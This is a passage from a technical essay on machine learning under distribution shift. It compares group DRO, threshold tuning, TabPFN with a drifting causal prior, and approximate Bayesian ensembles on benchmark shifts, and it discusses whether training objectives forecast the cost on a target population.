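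Much of the large improvement may come simply from lowering the threshold for predicting a rare outcome. The groups combine an attribute, such as sex, with the outcome, so people with a rare outcome form separate groups. Suppose that 10% of customers accept an offer, and that each customer has a score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for those who accept and 0 for the rest. The most accurate rule predicts acceptance for scores above 2.10. It is right for 46% of those who accept and 98% of the others, which is 93% overall. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it right for 84% of each group.

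Worst-group accuracy has risen by 38 points and the average of the two groups by 12, while overall accuracy has fallen by 9. Kim and colleagues report similar increases on a bank-marketing dataset, of 37 points for the worst group and 12 for the average across groups. A test that also gave ERM a tuned threshold would show how much group DRO adds beyond tuning the threshold.

Transfers between US states are a more natural shift, and the gains are smaller. Across three transfers, group DRO raised the average worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 68.3%. A second ambiguity set, which mixes predictions based on different subsets of the training data, raised it to 71.9%. From Massachusetts to Michigan, however, both methods did worse than the original model, whose worst-group accuracy was already 71.9%.

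### Bayesian methods on shifted data

TabPFN also offers a way to test priors. The network is pretrained to predict missing labels in millions of artificial tables, each generated by a randomly chosen causal model. It therefore approximates the Bayesian average for a prior over causal models, without further training on the user's data.

Helli and colleagues changed this prior so that the strengths of some causal links drift over time. They trained on earlier periods and predicted later ones. The table compares the modified prior with the best competing method on each measure. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

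| Datasets | Measure | Drifting prior | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 artificial | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| 8 artificial | Calibration error | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| 10 real | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| 10 real | Calibration error | 0.062 | 0.083 |

The baselines included the original TabPFN, with the same amount of pretraining and the same hyperparameter search. That search used later periods from 12 other datasets but none from the 18 test datasets. A separate test showed that the new way of encoding time contributed little, so most of the gain seems to come from the prior. The comparison is unusually close to a fair test, and it suggests that a prior can help under shift if it describes how the world might change.

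The drifting prior's gain on real data was modest, and it almost tied with its best rival when accuracy was measured instead by how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Real shifts may not resemble drifting causal links. On new data from the training periods, the drifting prior was slightly less accurate than the original TabPFN. ERM and a form of weight averaging did best among the Wild-Time methods, which include group DRO. Both did much worse than TabPFN on these small datasets, but they used a different class of model, so the gap is weak evidence about how priors compare with worst-case optimisation.

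For larger networks, Seligmann and colleagues compared approximate Bayesian averages with the ordinary penalised fit on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of natural shifts in satellite images, wildlife photographs, product reviews and similar data. Combining several approximate posteriors from separate training runs usually improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin.

The exception was adapting large pretrained language models, where such combinations worked poorly. The most accurate method there placed a distribution only on the last layer's weights, while the best-calibrated method fitted a normal distribution to the weights the network passes through during training.

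These results are more encouraging than those of Izmailov and colleagues, whose more exact averages did badly on corrupted images. The two studies used different shifts, networks and approximations, so their results do not contradict each other. Seligmann and colleagues left out methods designed for distribution shifts, so their study does not compare priors with DRO.

### Did the cost estimates come true?

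Most of this evidence concerns the quality of decisions. The DRO benchmarks report the average cost on test data or the accuracy, sometimes for the worst group or state. They do not compare the minimum of the DRO objective with the cost in the target population.

The Bayesian studies come closer because they report calibration. A classifier that is 90% confident on average in effect forecasts an error rate of 10%. If it is right only 70% of the time, the forecast is 20 points too low. Seligmann and colleagues use a signed calibration error that measures exactly this:

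accuracy − average confidence = forecast error rate − actual error rate.

A negative value means the forecast is too optimistic. The usual calibration error ignores the sign, but it is still an upper bound on the size of the mistake. With the drifting prior, for example, the forecast of the error rate on the real datasets was off by at most 6.2 percentage points on average. *Laplace Redux*, a 2021 study of approximate Bayesian neural networks, also reports calibration on five WILDS datasets, along with accuracy and other measures.

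Penalised networks also produce confidence scores, so these studies can compare priors with penalties. But confidence differs from the minimum of the penalised objective, which also includes the penalty, and it has no direct counterpart in DRO's worst-case cost.

Other methods predict a trained model's performance on a new population. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests 10 of them on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Their predictions are separate from the estimates that the training objectives return, so the results do not show which training method gives the most reliable forecast.

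There appears to be no study that compares how priors, penalties and worst-case objectives bias cost estimates under distribution shift. Such a study would need little beyond what existing benchmarks produce. The experimenters would save the minimum of each objective as the forecast and measure the same cost on the target, because a forecast of log loss cannot be checked against accuracy. They would also need to train each model close to the minimum, since early stopping leaves the objective higher. With census data, they could draw many training samples from California, then record the average gap between forecast and actual cost in every other state and how often the actual cost was higher.
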